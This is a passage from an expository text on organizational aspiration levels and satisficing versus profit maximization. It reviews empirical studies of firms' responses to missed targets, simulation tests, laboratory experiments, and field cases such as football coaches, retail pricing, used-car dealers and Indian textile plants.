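Peers can also help find the best threshold when the odds are unknown, a problem left over from the theory of optimal search. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, imagine a firm with many product managers, each using one design at a time. The payoff of a design is a random number between 0 and 1. A manager whose last payoff fell short of the aspiration level tries another design at random, while the others keep theirs. In every period, each design has a probability q of drawing a new payoff, perhaps because customers' tastes have changed. The firm wants the aspiration level that gives the highest long-run average payoff.

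If the aspiration is an absolute number, the best level is 1/(1 + √q), which falls as the market becomes less stable. A long search for an excellent design is hardly worthwhile if the design will soon be out of date. If the aspiration is a rank, such as beating a certain share of colleagues, the best share is 1 − 1/(1 + √q), which rises as the market becomes less stable. If managers compare themselves with the average, the best aspiration is always to match or beat it.

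| Chance that a payoff changes each period | Best absolute level | Best average-based level | Best rank-based level | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | the average | beat 9% of colleagues | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.83 | the average | beat 17% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.67 | the average | beat 33% | 0.67 |

When targets are based on rank, managers in a stable market need only avoid being among the worst. The few at the bottom search until they overtake someone, who then has to search, so the standard keeps rising even though the required rank stays the same. Having few managers search at once also helps, because a random new design yields only 0.5 on average. In an unstable market, many good designs go bad in the same period, and a low required rank would leave most of the affected managers content with poor designs.

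Colleagues' average payoff works as a target because, as in the compressor search, the best threshold equals the average payoff of the managers who use it. When everyone uses that threshold, managers can learn it from their colleagues' average payoff without estimating q.

All three kinds of aspiration do equally well when the firm sets them correctly, but their results differ when conditions change and nobody updates the target. Suppose q rises from 1 to 25 percent and the managers still hold out for 0.91. By Denrell and colleagues' formula, their average payoff falls to about 0.60, when it could have been 0.67. Managers who aimed only to match the average would have adjusted even without noticing the change in q.

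So a rough social comparison can lead satisficers to adopt the threshold a maximizer would have calculated. The conditions are fairly strict, though: all the managers draw from the same pool, they learn nothing from one design about the next, and their success doesn't depend on their colleagues'. Denrell and colleagues report similar but not identical results when search is costly. The advice to beat the average holds for every continuous payoff distribution they considered, but the rank-based result reverses for some distributions in which extreme successes are common.

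Their aspirations also stay fixed, whereas real ones adapt. In earlier models with adapting aspirations, which Denrell and colleagues review, slow adjustment usually works better, and peers' results are a better guide than the firm's own past results. If aspirations keep rising to match good results, managers can become dissatisfied with an option they should keep. The bonus targets in Luo and Shinkle's sample followed the company's own latest sales almost one for one, which is nearly the opposite of what worked better in these models.

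## What organizations do when they miss or beat a target

Cyert and March's theory predicts that companies search and change more as results fall below the aspiration level, and less as results rise above it. Researchers have tested this prediction in more than two hundred studies. On average, companies respond only slightly to a miss, and some become more cautious.

### A regression with a kink

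The usual test relates what a company does in one year to its results the year before. Researchers split the gap between performance P and the aspiration level A into two variables:

Above = P − A if P is higher than A, and 0 otherwise

Below = P − A if P is lower than A, and 0 otherwise

They then estimate

R = b₀ + b₁ × Above + b₂ × Below + controls

R is the response, such as research spending, and the controls are other influences on it, such as the company's age. b₁ and b₂ are the slopes of two straight lines that meet at the aspiration level. Using a single slope would mean assuming that a fall in returns from 14 to 12 percent has the same effect as a fall from 8 to 6. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) point out that most earlier studies of risk taking by companies made this assumption.

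A negative slope means lower performance goes with a larger response, as Cyert and March expected. The sign of b₂ is easy to misread because Below is a negative number. If b₂ is positive, the company responds less the further it falls short. Some researchers record shortfalls as positive numbers, which reverses the sign of b₂.

Suppose the refrigerator company aspires to a 10 percent return on assets and spends 2 percent of its sales on research when it earns exactly that, and that b₁ is −0.3 and b₂ is −0.1:

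| Return on assets (%) | Gap from the aspiration level (points) | Research spending (% of sales) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +4 | 0.8 |
| 12 | +2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | −2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −4 | 2.4 |

Each point of performance above the aspiration level lowers research spending three times as much as each point below raises it. Researchers call this relationship a kinked curve.

If managers stopped searching as soon as results were good enough, search would drop suddenly at the aspiration level and stay flat above it. This regression can't show a sudden drop because its two lines have to meet at that level. If researchers misjudge each company's aspiration level, the drops will appear at different points for different companies, and the regression may average them into a gentle slope.

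### Radio stations and shipyards

For thirty years, Cyert and March's prediction had little evidence behind it. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), Henrich Greve realized in 1993 that he could test it with data he had gathered for an unrelated dissertation. The data covered radio stations' market shares and changes in their format, which is the kind of programming a station offers, such as country music or news. Changing format is risky because the old listeners may leave before new ones arrive.

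Greve published the test in 1998. As Audia and Greve summarize it, falling performance made US stations take more risks whether they were above or below their aspiration level, but the effect was weaker below it. Comparisons with other stations had a strong influence.

The study also distinguished between more and less risky changes. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, praise it for this because many researchers assume that any change is risky. They class a station's move to a satellite format as a change and its adoption of an innovative format as a risky change.

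Greve next studied Japanese shipbuilders to see whether larger and older organizations behave in the same way. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) separates research spending from innovation launches. Poor performance should increase research spending because managers are looking for solutions, and it should also make them more willing to risk launching an innovation. High performance reduced both research intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) and the number of launches. In another paper on the industry, Greve (2003) found that high performance also slowed the growth of production assets.

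Greve's book *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (2003) brings these studies together. High-performing organizations quickly reduce their rate of change, whereas low-performing ones increase theirs only slowly, which is the same kink as in the table. This pattern doesn't prove that successful managers satisfice, since a company that is doing well may have less to gain from changing.

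### Why failure makes some companies cautious

Many researchers use prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, to explain risk taking after a missed target. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they accept more risk to escape a loss than to increase a gain. If the reference point is the company's target, managers who have missed it should be more willing to bet on a new factory than managers who have beaten it.

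In 1981, Barry Staw and colleagues predicted the opposite reaction. Under their threat-rigidity hypothesis, managers see poor results as a threat to the company's vital interests. Stress and anxiety narrow the information they take in, and they fall back on what they already know. In 1987, Lola Lopes gave a different reason for caution, arguing that most people have a strong need for security and deliberately avoid bad outcomes. After a bad year, the refrigerator company's managers might drop the idea of selling abroad because they are too stressed to consider it properly, or because they have decided that the company can't afford to lose the money.

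Audia and Greve reviewed the evidence and found only six studies in which performance below the aspiration level affected companies' risk taking. In four, companies took more risks as performance fell. In the other two they took fewer, contrary to what the researchers had predicted.

James March and Zur Shapira had already proposed a way to reconcile the two reactions. In their 1992 model, managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and the survival point, the level of performance at which the company fails. Managers take risks when they focus on the aspiration level, because they see a gap that a bold move could close, and avoid risk when they focus on the survival point, because they see failure getting closer.

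Audia and Greve added the rule that managers focus on either their aspiration level or the point at which the firm would fail, whichever is nearer to current performance. For example, suppose two refrigerator companies both aspire to a 10 percent return. The large one has cash, factories and easy access to loans, so it would fail only at −10 percent. The small one has heavy debts and would fail at 2 percent. This year both earn 5 percent, which puts them 5 points below their aspiration level. The large company is 15 points from failure, so its managers focus on the aspiration level and take risks. The small company is only 3 points from failure, so its managers focus on survival and avoid them.

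The switch comes halfway between the two reference points, at 0 percent for the large company and 6 percent for the small one. As results worsen, each company should therefore take more risks at first and then fewer. A regression that fits a single slope below the aspiration level would average these two phases.

Audia and Greve tested the idea on 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges, using 178 yearly observations from 1974 to 1995. They studied factory expansion, which is risky in this industry because demand fluctuates sharply and a shipyard's equipment is hard to use for anything else. The firms also honored lifetime employment guarantees, so they couldn't easily undo a decision to hire. Audia and Greve mainly measured growth in the value of machinery and an index of overall expansion, based mostly on machinery, other real assets and the number of workers.

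At first, return on equity seemed to have no reliable effect on machinery growth on either side of the firm's historical aspiration. Once Audia and Greve let the slopes vary with the number of employees, two opposite reactions appeared. The smallest firm had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. The final column below is calculated from their estimates:

| Outcome and performance measure | Slope below aspiration, smallest firm | Slope below aspiration, largest firm | Employees at which the slope changes sign |
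|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, return on equity | 0.74 | −2.67 | about 1,600 |
| Machinery, return on assets | 3.99 | −14.81 | about 1,500 |
| Overall expansion, return on equity | 1.30 | −1.27 | about 6,600 |
| Overall expansion, return on assets | 4.22 | −6.25 | about 4,000 |

The estimates in the top row imply that if return on equity is 10 percentage points below the aspiration level, the smallest firm ends the year with about 7 percent less machinery than if it had met its aspiration, and the largest with about 31 percent more. The evidence for caution in small firms is stronger than the evidence for boldness in large ones. In the bottom row, the slope for the largest firm is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

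The sample has only 11 firms, so the figures for the extremes depend heavily on a few companies. Audia and Greve still found the difference after controlling for operating cash flow, which is evidence against the explanation that small firms stopped expanding simply because they ran out of cash. They also found that expansion significantly increased small firms' debts and the share of their cash spent on interest, but had no such effect on large firms. Because expansion was a real danger to small firms, managers who maximized might have been just as cautious.

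Unlike radio stations, the shipbuilders did not respond to their peers' results. Audia and Greve suggest this is because shipyards differ from one another much more than radio stations do. When performance was measured by return on equity, the best-fitting aspiration level gave a weight of only 0.1 to the previous aspiration level, so it depended almost entirely on the latest result.

Managers may also avoid change by deciding that they haven't failed. In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) used an experiment and a field study to examine how people respond when two performance measures of unequal importance conflict. They describe the responses as self-enhancing, meaning that people interpret the results in a way that protects their good opinion of themselves. If the refrigerator company misses its profit target in a year of record market share, its managers can focus on the market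 share and see little need for change.

The time remaining also matters. Lehman, in *"Going for it" on fourth down*, analyzed 24,357 plays in National Football League games between 2000 and 2005. On fourth down, a team can kick the ball away or gamble on keeping possession. At a given level of performance, teams gambled more often as the game neared its end. Managers who are behind target in November may feel similar pressure. But a coach who simply maximized the chance of winning would also gamble when losing with two minutes left, because the team would have little to lose.

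### Search when results are good

Cyert and March expected some search to continue in good years. In slack search, managers use money the company doesn't otherwise need to fund projects that solve no pressing problem and that nobody would have approved in a lean year. At the refrigerator company, an engineer might finally get a budget to experiment with magnetic cooling. Since the engineer isn't trying to fix anything, the search can continue as long as the money lasts.

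Success removes the pressure to search, but if the profits accumulate, they also pay for more searching. Performance is one year's result, whereas slack, such as cash and unused credit, carries over from earlier years, so a company can have a terrible year and still have plenty of cash. Researchers can therefore separate the two effects.

Among Greve's shipbuilders, firms with more slack spent more on research, even though high performance reduced research spending. Slack had no effect on the growth of their production assets. Perhaps a firm with spare cash will let its engineers explore but won't build a dry dock unless it expects orders to fill it. In a study of shipbuilding innovations from 1972 to 2000, Greve (2007) argued that the two kinds of search affect new and existing capabilities differently, because developing new ones is riskier and harder to make routine.

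Leaving slack out of a regression can hide both effects. Suppose each point above the aspiration level lowers problem-driven research by 0.3 percent of sales, but also builds enough slack to raise exploratory research by the same amount. The estimate of b₁ would be zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that success has no effect on research.

*Aspirations, Beliefs and a New Idea* gives another reason why search might increase with performance. It revives a second model from the Carnegie School, the tradition that Simon, Cyert and March founded. In this model, search depends on the alternatives managers face and how hard those alternatives are to evaluate, not just on whether results are satisfactory. Computer simulations suggest that the model may explain cases in which search increases as performance improves, both above and below the aspiration level. This pattern is common in the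 data, and the aspiration model alone doesn't explain it well.

### What managers look for after a miss

Managers who need to raise profit can cut costs, although most researchers have assumed that search leads to innovation or risk. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* compares the two possibilities and finds that the evidence mostly supports cost cutting. Research spending rose steadily with performance relative to peers, so companies that lagged spent less. Greve found the reverse among shipbuilders.

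The conflict makes research spending a doubtful measure of search. Cutting it saves money this year, while most of its benefits would arrive later. If researchers count an increase after a miss as a search for innovations and a decrease as a search for savings, no result could contradict the theory. To test it fairly, they have to say in advance which response they expect, or find out what the managers looked at.

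Kacperczyk and colleagues measured risk and change separately in data on 3,225 actively managed US mutual funds from 1980 to 2006. Managers whose funds lagged behind others in the same firm took more risk. Those whose funds lagged behind outside rivals made more changes, but not necessarily risky ones. The researchers suggest that falling behind colleagues threatens a manager's job, while falling behind competitors looks like a problem for the organization. Risky changes were most common among managers who trailed their colleagues but were ahead of outside funds. Some of the risk that companies take after missing a target may therefore serve a manager's career more than the company's target.

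Which target managers miss may also affect where they search. *Different Aspirations, Different Directions*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, finds that companies search more broadly when they fall behind their peers and more deeply when they fall behind their own past results. The chief executive's focus on the past, present or future also influences the response. If the refrigerator company's return drops from 14 to 12 percent while its industry averages 8, its managers would be more likely to study their existing compressors more closely than to explore a new cooling technology.

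*(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search* shows that global pharmaceutical companies become more likely to search far from their existing technologies when they fall short on a primary goal. This doesn't fit well with Cyert and March's view that people first search close to what the company already does.

A company that knows it has fallen behind may still not know where to find something better. In *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) built a model to study when comparison with peers leads to good results for searchers who discover their options only as they go. These searchers use both an upper reference point, which serves as the aspiration level, and a lower one to guide their search. March and Shapira had used the idea that people watch more than one reference point to explain how much risk managers accept. The model applies it to where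 search leads.

### How small the average effect is

Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021) pooled the results of 113 studies in a meta-analysis, *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, to estimate average effects and explain why findings differ. They argue that most of the conflicts disappear once researchers distinguish between kinds of feedback, kinds of action and the conditions in which companies operate.

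Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, collected 263 effect sizes from 156 studies. Their pooled effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the performance measure, the type of aspiration level, and the organization's age and ownership. In an earlier version of the analysis, Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2018) reported stronger evidence for search than for change. That makes sense because managers can look for a solution without finding one, or find one that the rest of the company won't accept.

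The largest of these analyses, *Unfinished business* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, 2023), covers 205 studies, 516 effect sizes and about 3.4 million firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year). It found an average correlation of −0.076 between performance below the aspiration level and companies' responses, and no significant relationship for performance above that level.

The negative sign here means that companies respond more as they fall further short, but correlations run from −1 to 1, and −0.076 is very close to zero. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in responses that is associated with the shortfall, about 0.6 percent. Even −0.106, the strongest pooled effect in the predicted direction that Verver and colleagues found, corresponds to only 1.1 percent. If shortfalls and responses both follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.076, a company in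 the half that fell furthest short has about a 52 percent chance of responding more than the median company, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

The average may understate how strongly particular companies react. Researchers often have to guess the aspiration level, and errors in the guess usually weaken the correlation. Opposite reactions can also cancel out, as they did among small and large shipbuilders. Blettner and colleagues' statistical checks suggested that unpublished null results would not overturn the findings, so missing studies are probably not the main problem. Still, the evidence supports only a weak general tendency to respond to a miss, and companies differ widely.

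The lack of an average effect above the aspiration level is harder to interpret. Managers may stop searching once they reach the target, so that further success can't reduce search any more. Slack search may also replace problemistic search, or managers may ignore the target. Blettner and colleagues sorted the studies of successful companies by the sign of their correlations and found averages of 0.087 for the positive group and −0.077 for the negative group. But sorting pure noise by sign would also produce one positive and one negative average, so the split can't show that there are two kinds of successful company.

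Blettner and colleagues focused mainly on the people making the decisions. Below the aspiration level, the correlation was weaker in studies that included a chief executive's tenure or career experience (−0.059) than in studies that left it out (−0.110). It was stronger in studies that included education or specialist background (−0.166) than in those that didn't (−0.078). They conclude that long job experience makes managers overconfident and less responsive to failure, while expertise in a field makes them more responsive. Bonuses, stock options and salaries made no detectable difference below the aspiration level. Above it, studies that included bonuses, options or share ownership found smaller responses in both directions.

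These figures compare studies that measured a characteristic with studies that didn't, rather than experienced managers with inexperienced ones. Researchers who record executives' tenure may tend to study larger companies, where such records are easier to find, and larger companies may respond differently for reasons unrelated to tenure. A direct test would compare how new and long-serving chief executives react to similar shortfalls in similar companies.

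## Testing satisficing against profit maximization

A company that changes its strategy after a bad year may be satisficing. But its managers may also have learned from the bad year that the strategy is worth less than they thought, in which case changing it could maximize expected profit. Researchers studying radio stations and shipbuilders had trouble telling these explanations apart because they knew how each company's results compared with its past and its peers, but not what its managers expected from the alternatives.

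### Maximizers who look like satisficers

Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, simulated an industry in which every firm maximizes, to see whether the usual methods would wrongly detect satisficing. In each of 30 periods, 100 firms choose among five strategies. Firms using the same strategy equally share its total income, which fluctuates at random. Changing strategy has a small cost.

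In Sakhartov and Folta's simulation, a firm can't know next period's incomes, so it estimates them from past ones. For each strategy, it counts how often past incomes fell into each of twelve ranges and treats those frequencies as probabilities. It uses them to calculate each strategy's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes given the firm's attitude to risk, and picks the strategy with the highest. No firm has an aspiration level. The simulation was run 200 times and produced 600,000 observations.

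They then treated these firms as if they were real companies and repeated several well-known studies. For each firm, they calculated a historical aspiration from its past income and a social aspiration from the average income of firms with the same attitude to risk.

Some of those studies, including Lant's and the one by Mezias and colleagues, explain how managers set targets. The simulated firms had no targets, so Sakhartov and Folta used the income each firm expected from its chosen strategy in their place. Every effect went in the same direction as in the original studies. The targets in those studies may therefore have been forecasts rather than results that managers considered good enough.

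They also repeated Greve's analysis of radio stations. The simulated maximizers showed the pattern that Greve had predicted, with negative slopes that are steeper above the aspiration level:

| Slope | Greve's radio stations | Simulated maximizers |
|---|---|---|
| Above historical aspiration | −0.168 | −11.211 |
| Below historical aspiration | −0.054 | −9.971 |
| Above social aspiration | −0.187 | −0.968 |
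| Below social aspiration | −0.048 | −0.785 |

The two columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

The slopes are negative because when a strategy does badly, the firms using it add a low income to their records and expect less from it in future. Another strategy is then more likely to look better to them. The refrigerator company's managers might give up a product line after a poor year for the same reason, without asking whether the year was satisfactory.

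The kink is harder to explain by profit maximization. At the radio stations, the slopes above the aspiration level were three to four times as steep as those below it. Among the simulated maximizers they were only 12 and 23 percent steeper, and in a sample this large even small differences are statistically significant. The match between the maximizers and Greve's predictions also depended on the weight that the aspiration formula gives to the latest result. They matched at the best-fitting weight, 0.5, but in a separate check of 14 weights, the maximizers never met all of the predictions at once. So the simulation casts more doubt on studies that find only a negative slope than on those that find a sharp kink.

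Sakhartov and Folta propose that researchers test the two theories side by side. The simplest way is to add the opportunity cost of staying put to the usual regression:

Opportunity cost = highest expected wealth from any other strategy − expected wealth from the current strategy

If managers maximize, they should change strategy when this figure is positive, whatever their past results. If they satisfice, the figure should not affect whether they change strategy once the regression includes their aspirations.

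They ran this check and two others on three simulated populations. The second check estimates how strongly firms' choices respond to expected wealth, allowing for differences between firms. The third counts how many of the 14 weights confirm all of Greve's predictions.

| Simulated firms | Does a better alternative predict change? | Average response to expected wealth | Weights that confirm Greve's predictions |
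|---|---|---|---|
| All maximize | Yes | 1,997.9 | 0 |
| All satisfice | No | −0.9 | 12 |
| 60% satisfice, 40% maximize | No | 12.9 | 11 |

The opportunity-cost test works when all the firms behave alike, but it misses the maximizers in the mixed population. Estimating the average response detects them. Even in the population of pure maximizers, the slopes for historical aspirations stayed strongly negative after Sakhartov and Folta added opportunity cost, and only the kink disappeared. A researcher who looked only for a negative slope would have wrongly concluded that these firms satisfice.

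The tests are also harder to run on real companies than in the simulation, where Sakhartov and Folta knew exactly what each firm expected from every strategy. They suggest that a researcher could estimate a radio station's prospects from the audience for each format. But if those estimates are poor, past results may still predict change because they contain information about managers' expectations that the estimates lack.

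According to Sakhartov and Folta, Greve and other behavioral researchers had already acknowledged that maximizing could produce their results, but argued that it was unlikely in the settings they studied. Sakhartov and Folta reply that researchers should rule out maximizing with data rather than argument.

A defender of the behavioral theory could also object that the simulated firms forecast only from past incomes and don't anticipate what rivals will do. Managers who rely this heavily on experience already resemble the ones Cyert and March described. Sakhartov and Folta concede that better-informed maximizers would rely less on past performance, which might make the false result harder to produce. They also acknowledge that their findings, which show only that maximizers could have produced the same pattern, don't invalidate the earlier studies.

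### Experiments that record the search

Dean (2017) told students in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that choices alone can't show whether someone is satisficing or maximizing, because whatever they pick may have been the first acceptable option they found. A researcher who can see which options someone examined, and in what order, can check two predictions. Satisficers should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at them all, and they should be more likely to stop when they have found something better.

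Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested satisficing with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, such as seven plus four minus six. The students chose from 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven operations. They had no time limit and were paid the value of their choice in two randomly selected rounds.

They missed the best option 38 percent of the time and gave up $3.12 a round on average, or 17 percent of the highest available amount. With 40 long sums, they missed it 65 percent of the time and gave up $7.12. These figures overstate any mistake, because a maximizer would also want to save the effort of finding the best option.

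The students could change their selection at any time before submitting it, and these changes revealed part of their search. They nearly always switched from a lower amount to a higher one. Dean and his coauthors then estimated the amount at which they stopped:

| Number of options | Threshold with short sums | Threshold with long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $11.73 | $8.39 |
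| 40 | $16.38 | $10.39 |

The thresholds were lower for long sums. A maximizer should also set lower thresholds for them, because long sums take more work. But the number of options shouldn't matter to a maximizer, just as the number of suppliers didn't matter in the compressor search.

The size of the discrepancy can be calculated from the distribution of prizes, which averaged about $4. At a threshold of z dollars, the expected gain from checking one more sum is about 4e^(−z/4) dollars. For someone who weighs only money against effort, stopping at $10.05 makes sense if they value the effort of checking a short sum at 32 cents, but stopping at $16.38 makes sense only if they value it at 7 cents, even though the sums were equally difficult. Perhaps the students aimed for something close to the best prize they expected on the screen, which was about $12 among 10 options and $17 among 40.

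Another version of the experiment gave maximizers a reason to lower their thresholds over time. Each student's payment depended on the option selected at a random moment within two minutes, so further search became less and less likely to affect it. Dean and his coauthors found no evidence that thresholds fell. They suggest that the students used a rule that works adequately in many settings instead of calculating the best one for each.

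The rule isn't a perfect description. In this version, a fixed threshold correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with short sums and 78 percent with long ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In an eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), people under time pressure chose well among the items they had seen, but their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

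These experiments infer people's thresholds from their behavior. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009), in *Satisficing in sales competition*, asked for them directly. They had 128 students in Jena, Germany, play the managers of competing firms in markets with two sellers. A seller's profit was

profit = (D − x − y) × x

where x is the seller's own quantity, y is the rival's quantity, and D is the strength of demand, which could be 12, 24 or 48. For each level of demand, the students chose a quantity, predicted the rival's quantity, and named the profit that would satisfy them.

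Suppose demand is 24 and a student expects the rival to sell 8. The student's best quantity is also 8, which earns 64. If the student would be satisfied with 60, any quantity from 6 to 10 is good enough. A satisficer who stops at 6 gives up only 4, because profit changes slowly near its maximum.

In the first twelve rounds, the computer didn't let students continue until their plans were consistent with the profit they wanted. When a plan fell short, about two-thirds of their changes were to the desired profit, and only about one in six were to their own quantity. Simon's theory left open whether people would lower their standards or search harder. These students mostly lowered their standards, which took no calculation, whereas finding a better quantity meant working through the market again.

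In the next twelve rounds, students could submit unsatisfactory plans, but more than 60 percent in each round still submitted satisfactory ones. This is weak evidence for satisficing, since a maximizer's plan would also be satisfactory. Only about 3 percent of plans combined the best quantities with the highest profits the student could expect from them, which is stronger evidence. Most students asked for less profit than their own plans implied.

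However, the payment rule gave students a reason to ask for modest profits. Half the time, the experiment paid them the profit they had asked for if their actual profit was at least that high, and a lower amount if it wasn't. A student unsure about the rival could therefore gain by asking for less. Berninghaus and colleagues point out that modest demands were also common in a related experiment where this motive mattered less.

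### Football coaches and retail chains

Professional football coaches have much more at stake than laboratory participants and much more time to learn, and economists can calculate how well the coaches' decisions work. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, studied fourth downs, when a team must either kick or try to gain the yards it needs to keep the ball. If it tries and fails, the other team takes over on the spot. Romer explains that this decision should favor maximizing because it is comparatively simple, coaches earn extremely high pay, and they can easily learn from one another (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?*, 2006).

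Romer used play-by-play records from the first quarters of games, when scoring as many points as possible relative to the opponent is close to maximizing the chance of winning. He used dynamic programming to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field, which means calculating the value of each situation from what happens next and the value of the situation that follows.

A team two yards from the goal line can kick a field goal, which is almost certain to earn 3 points, or try for a touchdown, which is worth 7 points and works about three times in seven. Both choices earn about 3 points on average, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent starting from a very bad position, so going for the touchdown is clearly better. Romer's analysis implied that a team at midfield should go for it when it needs five yards or less, and that even a team 90 yards from scoring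 should go for it when it needs three or less.

When Romer's analysis favored going for it on fourth down, football coaches kicked about nine times out of ten. Better choices would have won a team roughly one extra game every three seasons. Romer measured the loss in games, not money, so a team could in principle have been maximizing profit if, for example, fans dislike failed gambles more than they enjoy successful ones. He also had to estimate the success rate of fourth-down attempts from third-down plays, because coaches so rarely went for it. If defenses play differently on fourth down, some of the apparent loss isn't real.

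Satisficing doesn't explain the mistakes well. If coaches were satisficing, those with losing records would have looked for a better rule while successful ones kept the old one, but caution was common throughout the league. A conflict of interest between owners and coaches is more plausible. The owner would rather win more games, but the coach makes the decision, and he may lose his job if he gambles and fails. He is at less risk if he kicks and loses, because that is what everyone else does.

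Ignorance was probably also a cause, although publishing the evidence didn't quickly change how coaches behaved. Michael Lewis wrote in an article for ESPN that professional football had resisted Romer's conclusion even though the paper had been online for more than four years. Coaches have since become much bolder. The Philadelphia Eagles used statistical advice on fourth downs when they won the championship for the 2017 season, and other teams went for it more often in the years that followed. Once the practice became respectable, a failed attempt was less dangerous to a coach's career, so the slow change fits both ignorance and fear of blame.

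Retail chains make a similar mistake with prices. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, used scanner data from 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although the stores served very different customers.

To calculate the best price for each store, they estimated how strongly its customers react to price changes. If a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by e percent, and each unit costs the store c, the most profitable price is

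p = c × e/(e − 1)

If a product costs a chain $2, its most profitable price is $4 in a rich town where e is 2 and $3 in a poorer town where e is 3. If the chain charges $3.50 in both, it loses about 2 percent of its profit on the product in the rich town and 5.5 percent in the poor one. The losses are fairly small because, as in the Jena experiment, profit changes slowly near its maximum.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year in profit by charging uniform prices across its stores. That would pay for a large pricing department, so the cost of calculating local prices is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People in the industry often mentioned managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. If managers leave a pricing routine unexamined because profits are acceptable, they are satisficing. If customers would resent paying more than people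 in the next town, uniform prices may be worth their cost.

The benchmark is somewhat uncertain because customers may react differently to short-lived price changes than to a permanent one. Average prices differed between chains roughly as profit maximization predicts. Managers seem to have adapted their chain's prices to its customers as a whole while forgoing profit in individual stores. One could test for satisficing by checking whether chains that miss their profit targets begin to set local prices sooner than similar chains that meet them.

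### Used-car dealers and textile plants

A used-car dealer has much less information than a supermarket, because few cars are exactly alike. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two BMW models on a German website for 15 months. They conclude that 97 percent of 628 dealers used an aspiration-level rule. A typical dealer first priced a car near the middle of the range for matching cars, waited about a month, and then cut the price by about 3 percent.

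The 97 percent includes 117 dealers, or 19 percent of the sample, who set one price and never changed it. A dealer who never adjusts isn't obviously following Simon's rule. The other evidence of rule-following is better. In interviews with 55 dealers, 88 percent said they considered price changes at fixed intervals, and only 6 percent said they changed prices when the market or their costs shifted. Some dealers offered matching cars at different prices on the same day because they had already cut the price of the one that had been on sale longer.

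Cutting prices this way can still be close to maximizing. The economist Edward Lazear showed in 1986 that a seller who doesn't know what customers will pay should start high and reduce the price if the item doesn't sell. Suppose a dealer thinks all customers would pay the same amount for a car, and that any amount up to €30,000 is equally likely. The best single price is €15,000, which brings in €7,500 on average. If the dealer can cut the price once, asking €20,000 and then €10,000 raises the average revenue to €10,000.

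In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, an earlier draft of the study, Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated that dealers earned an average profit of 18 percent, compared with the 7 percent they would have earned using a pricing strategy from a model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, some customers find the cheapest offer while others don't compare, and dealers vary their prices at random so that rivals can't reliably undercut them.

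But beating Varian's strategy doesn't show that the dealers maximized. A dealer who started higher, waited longer or made larger cuts might have earned more than 18 percent. To find out, a researcher would have to estimate the chance of selling each car at each price. The study shows that managers use thresholds, but not that the thresholds cost them money. The dealers' main difficulty seems to be not knowing what the next customer will pay.

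In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues changed how firms were run, which let them measure the profit the firms had been missing. The firms were large textile manufacturers near Mumbai, and many of their plants had disorganized piles of inventory and poor records of defects. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants, then stayed another four months at 14 of them, chosen at random, to help managers introduce better practices such as routine maintenance and systematic quality control.

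Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant gained roughly $300,000 a year in profit. The consulting was free to the firms but would have cost about $250,000 per plant at market rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year. The sample was small, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated plants would have improved as much without the consulting.

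Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was lack of information. Some owners hadn't heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would raise profits. An owner who expects no gain from a consultant maximizes expected profit by not hiring one. But some owners said they didn't need quality control because their quality was as good as that of local competitors. In Cyert and March's terms, they had met a social aspiration.

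Satisficing and ignorance are hard to separate here because satisficing can cause ignorance, as when the refrigerator company's managers left the pricing study undone and never learned what it was worth. An experiment could help by telling randomly chosen owners what the practices are worth. If those owners then adopted the practices even when profits were good, ignorance would be the better explanation.

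Time and conflict within firms also mattered. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so they made many decisions themselves and had little time to supervise changes. When researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, the original treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still much better managed than the control plants. Some of the abandoned practices may have taken more attention than they were worth, which the first year's profits couldn't reflect.

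### Does competition remove firms that don't maximize?

Even if managers use rough rules, competition might leave only the firms whose rules happen to maximize profit. Armen Alchian made a version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has gasoline stations, only the travelers on that road will keep going. An economist who knows which road has gasoline can predict where the remaining cars will be without knowing how the drivers chose.

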